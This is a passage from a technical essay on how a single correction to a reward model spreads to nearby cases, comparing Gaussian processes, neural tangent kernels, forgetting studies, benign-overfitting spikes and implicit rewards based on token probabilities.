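| 0.5 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| 0.8 | −0.60 | +0.28 |

The tangent kernel is symmetric, so training on the neighbour affects the pose as strongly as training on the pose affects the neighbour. A correction that spreads widely is therefore easier for other data to undo. If the correction is a narrow spike that barely affects the neighbour, training on that neighbour cannot strongly interfere with it. Many distant examples could still undo a narrow correction if their small effects added up.

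Interference also requires training examples that disagree with the correction. If a policy has found a strange pose that nobody labelled, the model's wrong scores around it are extrapolations, and there may be no nearby labels to undo the correction.

Networks do lose labels they had fitted. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) counted how often each example went from correctly to incorrectly classified during a single training run, and found that some did so frequently and others never did. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) shows that standard image, speech and language models forget examples over time, although in the worst case a model can retain an example forever.

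In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) tested which kinds of example a network forgets first. They trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, with 10% of the labels wrong, until it fitted every label. They then continued training it on the other half. The network soon forgot the wrong labels but never forgot a large fraction of the correct ones. In similar tests, networks forgot examples from rare groups slowly. A language model trained on film reviews also soon forgot wrong labels, and one of the first was a "positive" on the review "Lacks depth".

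This is worrying for anyone correcting a reward model, because in training, a true correction that contradicts the surrounding labels resembles a mistake more than a rare example. But Maini and colleagues removed the first half of the data before continuing training, whereas a developer can keep the correction in the training set and continue training the network on it.

The OLMo experiment shows the same fading in a language model. A document's effect peaked soon after the model saw it, then fell to 68% of the peak after another 1,000 to 2,000 updates and to 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Documents added near the end of training kept 82% of their peak effect, but their peaks were only about a quarter as high as those of early documents because the learning rate had fallen almost to zero.

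Not all memorised text suffers from interference. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) calculated how updates from different training data affect sequences that a model can reproduce word for word, in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. When a memorised sequence occurred more than five times in the data, other examples tended to push the model away from it, so the model needed repeated exposure. When it occurred five times or fewer, the push was close to zero on average. A single correction could belong to either group, and nobody can tell which from the label alone.

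*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) hardly supports the idea that networks barely change. It provides further evidence of interference, because a few new labels changed the model far too much. When a language model was fine-tuned on new facts about people or products, it lost its recall of old facts before it had learned almost any of the new ones. Recall recovered for a while and then declined when the new facts were about invented people, but it never recovered when they were about real people or products.

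### Spikes and benign overfitting

A network can also fit a correction perfectly while leaving its neighbours alone. With a single input, such as the robot's knee angle, three ReLU units are enough. Writing $\phi(z)=\max(z,0)$, the function

$$\frac{h}{w}\Big[\phi(x-x_0+w) - 2\phi(x-x_0) + \phi(x-x_0-w)\Big]$$

equals $h$ at $x_0$ and falls to zero at distance $w$ on either side. With $h=-2$ and $w=1°$, adding this spike to the reward model lowers the pose from +1 to −1 and leaves every state more than one degree away at +1. The gain is 1 and the spread is zero almost everywhere.

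A proof in *Deep lifts* (2026) uses a similar construction, which places a flat-topped bump over each corrupted training label and outputs exactly zero elsewhere. Narrower bumps need larger weights. These constructions show that a network can represent a spike, but not that ordinary training will produce one.

Interest in spikes comes mainly from research on benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts new cases well. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, study kernels made of two parts:

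$$k(x,x') = \tilde{k}(x,x') + \rho\,\check{k}_\gamma(x,x').$$

The first part, $\tilde{k}$, is an ordinary smooth kernel. The second is a spike with a small height $\rho$ and a very small width $\gamma$, so it has almost no effect except at the training points. Away from those points, the predictions nearly match those of a smooth Gaussian process with noise variance $\rho$. At each training point, the spike adds the difference between that smooth prediction and the label.

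The one-label formula shows when a spike does most of the work. Let $c$ be the variance of the smooth part at $x_0$ before the correction, given the earlier labels. Just outside the spike, the spread is

$$\frac{c}{c+\rho}.$$

With $c = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the spread is 0.91, so an isolated correction still changes its neighbourhood. If people had already given ten labels of +1 to states very close to the pose, those labels would reduce $c$ to about 0.01 and the spread to 0.09. After the correction, the pose would score −1, but its neighbours would fall only to 0.82.

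A smooth Gaussian process with noise variance 0.1 would also lower the neighbours to 0.82. But it would leave the pose itself at about 0.82, so the developer could see that one label had not outweighed the other ten. With the spike, someone who checked only the corrected case would think the repair had worked.

Haas and colleagues prove that, when the number of input dimensions is fixed, many common kernels cannot overfit benignly. If a model fits a constant fraction of the noise and is not much rougher than the smoothest function through the data, its error on new cases stays above a fixed fraction of the noise variance, however large the dataset. The result covers the kernels that describe infinitely wide ReLU networks. But if $\rho$ and $\gamma$ shrink at suitable rates as the dataset grows, the two-part kernel fits every label and its excess error on new cases still goes to zero.

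They also trained two-layer networks with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points around a circle. The ordinary ReLU network fitted the points too smoothly, so each noisy label distorted the predictions around it. They added a rapid sine wave with an amplitude of only about 0.014 to the activation function. This network fitted the noise with sharp spikes, and its predictions elsewhere were close to optimal. Removing the sine component after training left the underlying smooth function.

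This is mixed evidence for the claim that networks barely change. Training can produce spikes, but a standard network in low dimensions did not develop them. Park and colleagues later proved that networks with the ordinary ReLU activation can learn a smooth fit plus spikes. However, most of the hidden units must start out active only in tiny patches of the input space, which is not how developers usually initialise a network.

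More dimensions give a model other ways to isolate a label. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all work on benign overfitting in networks concerns inputs with many more dimensions than examples. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) describes how, in linear regression, a single example can have a large effect along a direction in which the data hardly vary. Replacing that example changes the fitted function noticeably but makes little difference to the average error on new cases.

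Benign overfitting helps with noisy labels because a random mistake contains no information about similar cases. If someone accidentally labels a proper stride −1, the error should stay at that one state. But if the stationary pose deserves −1, slightly different stationary poses do too, and a model that changes only the labeled pose still gets them wrong. The two labels can look identical in the dataset, since each is a −1 surrounded by +1s, and only the person who gave the label knows how far it should spread.

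### Evidence from memorised labels

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, came close to measuring the gain and spread of single labels. They define the memorisation of a training example as the probability that the network gets it right when trained with it, minus the probability when trained without it. The example's influence on a test example is the same difference, computed for the network's answer on the test example. To estimate both, they trained thousands of networks on random subsets of the data.

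CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images in 100 classes. For 18,099 of them, including the image in training raised the probability of classifying it correctly by at least 0.25. But there were only 1,015 pairs in which one of these memorised images raised the accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15, so at most 6% of them had such an effect. This is the strongest evidence here for high gain with low spread in ordinary networks.

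This evidence is limited, however, because the test set might have contained no close match for most of the memorised images. The memorised labels did spread, mostly to images that looked very similar, and the effect could be large where the test set contained a close match. Removing the influential training images reduced accuracy on the affected test images from 72% to 45%.

Several studies of wrong labels also suggest that networks can store exceptions separately from a general rule. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on addition problems, some of which had wrong answers. At first the models gave the correct answers even to the mislabelled sums, though they had never seen those correct answers. This supports interference, since the rule learned from the other sums outweighed the individual labels. Later the models memorised the wrong answers too, but still solved new sums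 almost perfectly, as one would expect if the exceptions spread little to other sums.

Liu and Lu found a similar separation in networks that learned addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. Even with 80% of the labels wrong, keeping only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit's weights recovered almost perfect accuracy on new sums. The remaining frequencies mostly stored the wrong answers. Before this filtering, however, the wrong labels badly corrupted the network's answers to new sums, so their effect was not confined to the mislabeled examples.

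*The Loss Kernel* (2025) examined an image classifier trained with 1,000 deliberately mislabelled photographs. When images were grouped by how their losses varied together as the weights changed, the mislabelled ones formed a separate cluster. Fitting them also required more precise weights than fitting the others. These results indirectly support the idea that the network stores such labels separately, and suggest that later training could easily disturb them.

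The experiments by Attri and Guth are harder to interpret. Twenty networks that had fitted the same random labels agreed on the training images but made confident, conflicting predictions on new ones. If each label had spread consistently to similar images, the networks should have agreed more. But fitting the labels did change the predictions on new images, in ways that depended on the random starting weights.

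Finally, one result from the OLMo experiment is hard to reconcile with the view that networks barely change. The log-probability per token of scientific papers the model had never seen rose by 0.042, because the added documents included many similar papers. Papers that were themselves added once gained only a further 0.023. Updates with a tiny effect on each document can therefore add up to a larger change in documents outside the training set. The gain on unseen papers came from about 61 million tokens of added text, so it does not measure how far the effect of any single document spreads.

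## The case that the model class is not the cause

In both a Gaussian process and a neural network, a correction changes the score of any case in proportion to the residual and to the kernel between that case and the corrected one. The results can still look very different, but that may be due to the kernel, the weight of the older labels and the length of training. On this view, steps 2 and 3 of the argument compare a Gaussian process with a well-chosen kernel to a network that has taken one small training step.

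### One rule with two step sizes

Both one-label formulas have the form

$$r'(x) - r(x) = a\,K(x,x_0)\,\big(y - r(x_0)\big),$$

where $K$ is a kernel and $a$ is a step size.

| | Gaussian process | One gradient step on a network |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel $K$ | Covariance $k$, given the earlier data | Tangent kernel $\Theta$ |
| Step size $a$ | $1/(k(x_0,x_0)+\sigma^2)$ | $\eta/N$ |
| Gain | $k(x_0,x_0)/(k(x_0,x_0)+\sigma^2)$ | $\eta\,\Theta(x_0,x_0)/N$ |
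| Spread | $k(x,x_0)/k(x_0,x_0)$ | $\Theta(x,x_0)/\Theta(x_0,x_0)$ |

If the two kernels were equal and a developer set $\eta/N$ to $1/(k(x_0,x_0)+\sigma^2)$, one gradient step would give exactly the Gaussian process's new scores.

Comparisons follow the same pattern. Suppose a person prefers answer $c$ to answer $d$, and the network gave $d$ a probability $p$ of being the better one. One gradient step on the Bradley–Terry loss changes the score at $x$ by

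$$\frac{\eta\,p}{N}\,\big[\Theta(x,c) - \Theta(x,d)\big].$$

As in the Gaussian process, scores rise for cases tied to the chosen answer and fall for cases tied to the rejected one.

One real difference is that $k$ already takes the earlier labels into account and $\Theta$ does not. A gradient step on the correction alone can therefore disturb the scores of the other examples, and later steps on those examples have to restore them. Suppose the stationary pose has a neighbour with a label of +1, and the spread between them is 0.8. Training on the correction and then on the neighbour left the pose at +0.28, but if the developer keeps alternating between the two, each round multiplies the remaining error at the pose by 0.64, the square of the spread. After ten rounds the pose scores −0.98 and the neighbour +1. This kind of interference is temporary as long as both labels stay in the training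 set and the model can tell the two cases apart.

### Results for very wide networks

Two kinds of theorem connect neural networks to kernels. They are easy to confuse because both concern networks whose hidden layers grow infinitely wide.

The older kind of result concerns networks with random weights. Radford Neal showed in 1994 that such a network with one hidden layer approaches a Gaussian process as the layer grows. The output is a sum of independent contributions from many hidden units, so by the central limit theorem the outputs at any set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the result to many layers and showed how to calculate the kernel one layer at a time. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also formalised Neal's result and extended it to deep networks.

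Exact Bayesian inference with such a network, using the distribution of its random weights as the prior, gives the Gaussian process update formula, with a kernel determined by the architecture. Lee and colleagues tested this on two standard sets of small images. The best Gaussian processes often beat networks trained by gradient descent, and the trained networks' accuracy approached that of the Gaussian process as the networks grew wider.

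Developers rarely do exact Bayesian inference, however. They use gradient descent, which the newer results address. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that in the infinite-width limit, the tangent kernel converges to a fixed function at initialization and stays constant throughout training. Each weight moves very little, but so many weights move together that the output can still change a great deal. Because the kernel is fixed, the one-step formula holds at every step, and with squared loss the scores at any time have an exact formula.

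Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* how the two kinds of result fit together. If a developer freezes the hidden layers at their random starting values and trains only the output layer to convergence by gradient descent, each trained network is a random draw from the Gaussian process posterior. If the developer trains all the layers, the outcome is kernel regression with the tangent kernel, and the trained networks are not draws from the posterior of any probabilistic model.

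A trained network's output is the random function it started with plus the changes from training. The starting function has Neal's covariance, while training spreads each change according to the tangent kernel. The sum is a draw from a Gaussian process posterior only if the two kernels are the same. Jacot and colleagues show that the tangent kernel is Neal's covariance plus a term for learning in the lower layers, so the two agree when only the output layer learns. They can also agree, up to a constant factor, when all layers learn in a purely linear network without bias terms.

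For the scores themselves, this matters little. If $X$ is the set of training inputs and $Y$ their labels, the average prediction of a wide, fully trained network is

$$\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,Y,$$

which is the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with zero prior mean, kernel $\Theta$ and no label noise. The same algebra covers a correction. If the network already fits its data and then trains on those data plus one new label until it fits everything, the gain is 1. The spread is the same as in the noise-free Gaussian process, including the effect of the earlier labels.

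The difference between Gaussian processes and neural networks does matter for uncertainty. Some of the best robotics results came from choosing questions by posterior variance. Disagreement among several networks trained from different random starts is not a posterior variance when all the layers train, so it is not an equivalent substitute. *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes* (2019) criticises the wide-network limit on this point. It instead approximates the posterior over a finite network's weights with a Gaussian and shows that this is equivalent to Gaussian process regression, in one version with the tangent kernel.

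The proofs can require enormously wide networks. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) builds on a theorem that requires the width to grow with the sixth power of the number of training examples. For a thousand examples, that factor alone is $10^{18}$. Experiments are more encouraging. Lee and colleagues (2019) trained networks of different widths on 128 images of handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps, and the relative change in the tangent kernel shrank roughly in proportion to the width. Fixed-kernel predictions also closely matched real training for some practical architectures.

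### Gaussian processes that barely change

The worked example for Gaussian processes had a gain of 0.91 because nobody had labelled anything near the stationary pose. Suppose instead that people have already labelled that exact pose +1 on $n$ occasions. With signal variance $s^2$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the gain for the next label is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{n + 1 + \sigma^2/s^2}.$$

The table uses the same values as before, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, and a correction from +1 to −1.

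| Earlier labels of +1 | Gain | New score, pose | New score, one length-scale away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | −0.82 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 48% | +0.05 | +0.42 |
| 10 | 9% | +0.82 | +0.89 |
| 100 | 1% | +0.98 | +0.99 |

With ten earlier labels, the gain is 1/11.1 and the pose's score falls only from +1 to +0.82. A neural network trained to convergence on the same eleven labels would also score it +0.82. The Gaussian process's score would become negative only after eleven labels of −1. The spread is 0.61 in every row, so the Gaussian process here has low gain and high spread, the combination that step 3 of the argument attributes to networks.

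In either model, the developer can raise the gain by giving the correction more weight. In the Gaussian process, setting the new label's noise variance to 0.001 returns the gain to 91%, even with the ten earlier labels.

A supporter of Gaussian processes could reply that a gain of 9% is the right response when ten labels oppose one, and that the developer can predict it from the model's low posterior variance. This is a fair point in favour of Gaussian processes as tools, but a supporter who makes it concedes that the size of the change depends on the evidence.

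### Stopping early

Networks usually have no explicit noise variance, but stopping training early has a similar effect because the model then fits only part of the residual. Both noise variance and early stopping shrink narrow corrections more than broad ones.

The pose and its neighbour from the earlier example have a spread of 0.8, and both start with a score of +1. The developer trains on both labels together, −1 for the pose and +1 for the neighbour, with a fixed tangent kernel. One unit of training is the amount that would close 63% of the residual if the pose were the only example.

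| Units of training | Pose (label −1) | Neighbour (label +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 0.5 | +0.31 | +0.50 |
| 1 | −0.02 | +0.35 |
| 2 | −0.30 | +0.36 |
| 5 | −0.63 | +0.63 |
| 20 | −0.98 | +0.98 |

At first the two scores fall together, even though the neighbour's label has not changed, and they separate only later, because the kernel makes them move together nine times as fast as they move apart. A Gaussian process with the same kernel, a prior mean of +1 and a noise variance of 0.1 on each label gives scores of −0.61 and +0.72, close to the network's after five units.

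Jacot and colleagues prove the general result that learning is fastest along the directions in which the kernel varies most. Arora and colleagues used this to explain why networks fit true labels faster than random ones. On images of digits and everyday objects, true labels lay mostly along the fast directions, while random labels lay more along the slow ones. When the kernel ties neighbouring cases closely together, a briefly trained network will therefore spread a correction too broadly, because exceptions to a general rule take a long time to learn.

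### How far a wide ReLU network spreads a correction

Arora and colleagues also give an exact tangent kernel for a simple case, a very wide two-layer ReLU network in which only the first layer learns. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ to each other, in radians, the kernel is $\cos\theta\,(\pi-\theta)/2\pi$. Dividing by its value at zero angle gives the spread:

$$\text{spread} = \cos\theta\left(1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}\right).$$

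These are the same two factors as in the two-layer formula from He and Su. The cosine is the inner product of the inputs, and $1-\theta/\pi$ is the fraction of units active at the corrected case that are also active at the other case.

If only the output layer learns, the network is one of Neal's Gaussian processes. *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) gives its kernel, which leads to a spread of $(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta)/\pi$. The table compares both, on the same inputs, with a Gaussian process that has an ordinary squared-exponential kernel and a length-scale of 0.67.

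| Angle between inputs | Network, first layer learns | Network, output layer learns | Squared-exponential Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 30° | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 60° | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 120° | −0.17 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Up to 60°, the network with a trained first layer spreads a correction about as far as the Gaussian process with the hand-picked squared-exponential kernel. If that network trains on the pose alone until the pose scores −1, the score of a state 30° away falls from +1 to −0.44.

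The columns do differ at large angles. With a trained first layer, the spread becomes negative beyond 90°, so penalising one state leads to slightly higher scores for states past that angle. Training the output layer instead spreads about a third of the change to inputs at right angles to the corrected one. These effects come from the particular kernels, and a developer who dislikes them can train different layers or choose another architecture.

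### Measurements in trained networks

The ReLU formulas describe networks at the start of training, when their weights are random. He and Su measured the spread during training, on two artificial datasets in which the points of each class lay along a curve or a folded surface. They compared the relative change (the absolute value of the spread) with the distance between points, measured along the curve or surface.

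| Dataset | Correlation, ReLU network | Correlation, linear network |
|---|---|---|
| Curve wound around a ring | −0.97 | −0.48 |
| Folded surfaces | −0.92 | −0.14 |

A network with smooth sigmoid units gave a correlation of −0.99 on the first dataset. The linear networks, which were the same size but had no nonlinear units, changed distant points almost as much as near ones. Their average relative change on the first dataset was 0.68, against 0.44 for the ReLU network. The main difference in this experiment was therefore between nonlinear and linear models. A Gaussian process with a linear kernel would have the same problem as the linear networks.

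He and Su also gave ResNet-152, a large image classifier already trained on a standard photograph collection, one more training step on a picture of a tabby cat. Its prediction for a tiger cat changed much more than its prediction for a warplane, although the warplane picture was closer to the tabby picture in raw pixel values. Repeating this with 50 tabby cats gave a statistically significant difference in the same direction. However, when they divided each change by the change at the tabby cat, the average was higher for warplanes (6.6) than for tiger cats (4.4). The evidence for local spread is much clearer in the artificial datasets.

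Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, came closest to measuring a length-scale for trained networks. They define stiffness as the alignment between the loss gradients of two examples, usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them. When stiffness is positive, a small gradient step on one example also lowers the loss on the other. For a model with a single output, the cosine equals the tangent kernel divided by the product of the lengths of the two output gradients, with its sign reversed if one prediction is too high and the other too low.

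Fort and colleagues trained image classifiers, froze the weights at various stages and calculated the stiffness for pairs drawn from fixed sets of usually about 500 images. For images of the same class, they plotted stiffness against the distance between the inputs and estimated the distance at which the average first fell to zero, which they call the dynamical critical length. It corresponds loosely to a length-scale, but nobody chooses it directly. It shrank as training went on, and it was smaller with higher learning rates, even among networks at the same training loss.

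Over a whole training run, the learning rate changes the weights at which the tangent kernel is calculated, and therefore how far later corrections spread, even though it does not affect the spread of a single step.

These results also partly support the view that networks barely change. Once a network started to overfit, stiffness fell towards zero even within a class, so a step that helped one image no longer consistently helped others in that class. Fort and colleagues saw a similar decline within classes when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A correction to an overtrained reward model could therefore have a high gain and little useful spread. But updates to the same architecture spread much more widely earlier in training, so the problem comes from training too long.

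The later paper *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) seems to show the opposite. It applied He and Su's measure to networks that predict numbers, and found that the relative change was small early in training, rose quickly and then stayed large. The two results may differ partly because relative change ignores direction. If a step raises half of the nearby scores and lowers the other half by the same amount, the relative change is large while the average stiffness can be zero. The tasks also differed, since Fort and colleagues studied classifiers. A reward model outputs a number but usually learns from comparisons with a loss designed for classification, so neither study settles how the spread of a correction would change as a reward model trains.

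### Kernels that change during training

The best reply to this view is that real networks do not have a fixed kernel. A developer can inspect a Gaussian process's kernel before anyone gives a correction, but a network's tangent kernel depends on millions or billions of weights, all of which may change as the network learns the correction. A Gaussian process's kernel can change too. Daniel and colleagues refitted their kernel's parameters as ratings came in, but a handful of parameters is much easier to track.

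It is therefore important to know how much the kernel moves when a developer fine-tunes a large network that has already learned a lot. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this with the language model RoBERTa-base on 14 tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They used 16 or 64 training examples per class. For each task they checked whether

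- regression with the tangent kernel of the original model reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance,
- a linear approximation around the original weights recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning,
- the kernel stayed similar from before to after fine-tuning.

Kernel regression matched fine-tuning reasonably well on 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 tasks consistently met all the conditions. On one set of film reviews, with 16 examples per class, the kernel reached 88.3% accuracy and ordinary fine-tuning reached 89.0%. On a task of sorting questions by type, the kernel reached 56.0% and fine-tuning 80.3%, so the fixed kernel missed much of what fine-tuning learned. Malladi and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and advise readers to look at the underlying numbers.

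How closely fine-tuning matched the kernel depended heavily on the prompt. Fine-tuning stayed close to kernel behaviour when the researchers turned the task into filling a blank in a natural sentence. When they instead added a new output layer and used no prompt, the gap grew to as much as 16 percentage points on tasks where it had been 3. Reward models also have a new output layer, so this result weakens the case for applying the kernel formula to them. However, the researchers' theory predicts kernel behaviour when the model already nearly solves the task and needs only a mild change. A trained reward model that receives one correction is closer to that situation than a language model starting a new task.

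Malladi and colleagues also show that the shared formula needs a change for Adam, an optimiser that developers often use for language models. Early in training, Adam behaves roughly as if it used only the sign of each entry in the gradient. For a step on one example, the change in score at $x$ is then

$$r'(x)-r(x) \approx \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(y-r(x_0)\big)\;\nabla_\theta r(x)\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\theta r(x_0)\big).$$

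The size of the residual no longer affects the first step, so a score that is wrong by 2 moves by the same amount as one that is wrong by 0.2. The kernel is also no longer symmetric, so a step on the pose can affect its neighbour more than a step on the neighbour affects the pose. The spread still comes from a kernel, but not the one in the table of formulas. Malladi and colleagues cite a result by Littwin and Yang that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large.

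In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied larger and newer models, fine-tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weights. The tangent kernel changed during training, but mostly in overall size. The cosine similarity between the kernel before and during training, treating each kernel's table of values as one long vector, stayed above 0.99. Multiplying the whole kernel by a constant changes the gain per step but not the spread, so this result suggests that a developer could estimate the spread of a correction before training on it.

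A cosine of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it sounds, though. Suppose a kernel for two cases has values of 1 on the diagonal and 0.1 off it. Doubling the off-diagonal value to 0.2 doubles the spread between the cases, yet the cosine similarity between the two kernels is still 0.995, because the large diagonal values dominate the comparison. Wang and colleagues prove that training follows the original kernel up to an error term, but for a cosine of 0.99 their bound allows an error of about 14% of the product of the kernel's overall size and the size of the loss gradient. That error could be much larger than the effect on a distantly related case.

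They also used the kernel to select training data. They started with 1,000 examples from a specialist field such as medicine or law and added 9,000 general examples whose tangent kernel with the specialist ones was high. Average performance rose by 8.7 points for Llama and 5.1 for Qwen, compared with less than 1 point from the specialist examples alone, and examples selected this way helped more than those selected by other methods. The kernel is therefore informative about which examples affect which others, at least when thousands of them act together.

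A developer can also hold the kernel still on purpose. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty on the distance between the new weights and the pretrained ones:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,|\theta-\theta_0|^2.$$

Their bound on how far the weights can move grows in proportion to training time without the penalty, but levels off at a value proportional to $1/\lambda$ with it. The penalty therefore keeps the model closer to its linear approximation, and so to regression with the original tangent kernel. Their general bound on the gap in outputs still grows with training time, so the guarantee is most useful for short runs, such as training on a single correction. Too strong a penalty can reduce performance, and in the template it would also lower the gain, because the weights could not move far enough to fit the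 new label.

A fixed kernel is not always desirable. He and Su used the relative change between images to sort unlabelled handwritten digits into two groups. For fives and eights, accuracy was 75.9% when the network had first learned to tell these digits from others, and 50.9%, about chance, when it started from random weights. The trained network's kernel grouped the images better. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* argues that the Gaussian process limit it studies has an equivalent flat representation, without the layers of a deep network, so developers who want the benefits of depth may need to avoid Gaussian process behaviour.

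## The case that large pretrained models spread corrections by meaning

Language models learn from large amounts of text before they become reward models. According to the fourth view, this training gives them a measure of which cases are alike, which the designer of a Gaussian process has to choose by hand. If so, marking one answer as bad should also lower the scores of other answers with the same fault, even if they share no words with it.

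The linear layer of a reward model takes as input a hidden representation that pretraining has already organised largely by meaning. Texts with similar meanings therefore tend to have similar representations before the reward model is trained on any comparisons.

### Rewards read from the hidden representation

Razin and colleagues worked out how one comparison changes the score of an answer outside the training data. They assume that only the linear layer learns and the representations stay fixed. Let $h(x)$ be the hidden representation of a prompt and answer $x$, and let $u$ be the weights of the linear layer, so that $r(x) = u\cdot h(x)$. A person prefers answer $c$ to answer $d$, and the model had given $d$ a probability $p$ of being the better one. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ adds $\eta\,p\,(h(c)-h(d))$ to $u$. The score at $x$ then changes by

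$$r'(x)-r(x) = \eta\,p\;h(x)\cdot\big(h(c)-h(d)\big).$$

This is the earlier tangent-kernel formula for a comparison, with the inner product of two representations as the kernel. An answer's wording affects the result only through its representation.

Suppose someone asks for the source of a statistic. The rejected answer cites a made-up source, while the chosen answer states that it has none and explains at some length how to look for one. In this invented example, each answer's representation has only two numbers. The first is positive for honest answers and negative for fabricated ones, and the second grows with length. The chosen answer is $(1, 1)$ and the rejected one is $(-1, 0)$, so the difference is $(2, 1)$. Both answers start with the same score, so $p = 0.5$, and the learning rate is 0.2.

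| Answer | Representation | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | (1, 1) | +0.30 |
| Rejected answer | (−1, 0) | −0.20 |
| Rejected answer in other words | (−0.9, 0.1) | −0.17 |
| Short answer on another topic with an invented source | (−0.6, 0) | −0.12 |
| Long answer with an invented source | (−0.5, 1) | 0.00 |
| Long answer that needs no source | (0, 1) | +0.10 |

The reworded answer's score falls 85% as far as the rejected answer's, and the penalty also extends to another topic. But the chosen answer happened to be longer, so the same step rewards length, and the score of the long answer with an invented source does not fall. It would have fallen if the two compared answers had been equally long. The dimensions of real representations are not labeled as they are in this example, so a developer cannot easily see which accidental differences a comparison has rewarded.

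This kernel also differs from the squared exponential because a correction's effect does not fade with distance. The reward for an answer at $(-2, 0)$ would fall by 0.40, twice as much as the reward for the rejected answer.

A Gaussian process can use the same kernel. With no earlier data, it would spread this comparison in exactly the same proportions. The benefit comes from the pretrained representation, which a Gaussian process can also use.

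When the whole network trains, the formula has extra terms because the representations also change. Razin and colleagues could not interpret these terms in general, since they depend on the architecture. But they trained all the parameters in their experiments and still found the pattern that the simple formula predicts.

### Rewards defined by token probabilities

The same language model can provide a reward without a linear layer. This implicit reward compares the probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ that the model now gives an answer $y$ with the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ that it gave before training:

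$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The network is almost identical, but a comparison spreads very differently.

Razin and colleagues again hold the representations fixed and train only the layer that produces token probabilities. The change in another answer's reward is then a sum over pairs of positions, one in that answer and one in an answer from the comparison. Let $a$ and $b$ be the tokens at the two positions, and let $P_a$ and $P_b$ be the model's next-token distributions there. Each pair contributes the inner product of the representations just before the two tokens, multiplied by the coefficient

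$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[a=b] - P_b(a) - P_a(b) + \sum_v P_a(v)\,P_b(v).$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[a=b]$ equals 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Pairs involving the chosen answer count positively, and those involving the rejected answer count negatively. The value of $\rho$ is positive when the tokens match, and likely to be negative when they differ but each would be plausible in the other's place. Synonyms often fit this second case, so raising the reward of one answer can lower the reward of another that means the same.

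One-word answers show how this happens. Suppose a model can answer a question in four ways, and a person prefers "yes" to "no". The training step raises the raw score for "yes" by 0.1 and lowers the raw score for "no" by 0.1, and the model then rescales all four probabilities so that they add up to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the rewards change by approximately these amounts:

| Answer | Probability before | Change in reward |
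|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | +0.06 |
| Sure | 0.3 | −0.04 |
| No | 0.1 | −0.14 |
| Never | 0.1 | −0.04 |

"Sure" loses exactly as much reward as "never", even though it agrees with the preferred answer. Razin and colleagues prove that this holds throughout training when all the training answers are one token long and the representations stay fixed. The implicit reward's accuracy at ranking two tokens that were absent from the training data stays at 50%. A linear layer trained on the same comparisons can rank such tokens correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad ones.

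### The paraphrase test

Razin and colleagues tested this prediction with statements that a language model can agree or disagree with. They drew 80 training prompts and 40 test prompts at random from a set about agreeableness. For each prompt, the chosen answer agreed, in one of four handwritten wordings such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected answer disagreed, in one of four others such as "My judgement: no". They then tested the reward models on new wordings, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

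| Answers | Prompts | Accuracy, linear layer | Accuracy, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Training and test | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Paraphrased | Training | 1.0 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | Test | 1.0 | 0.019 |

The figures are averages over four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, each trained three times. The implicit reward's accuracy was below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it had learned to prefer the paraphrased disagreements, and the correction had spread to the new wordings in the wrong direction.

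The wording may have contributed to this reversal. Both paraphrased agreements began with "My response", while two of the four original disagreements began with "My judgement". Training that made "My judgement" less likely would also have made "My" less likely as an opening word. The formula describes this kind of dependence on tokens, but other paraphrases might have produced a less extreme reversal.

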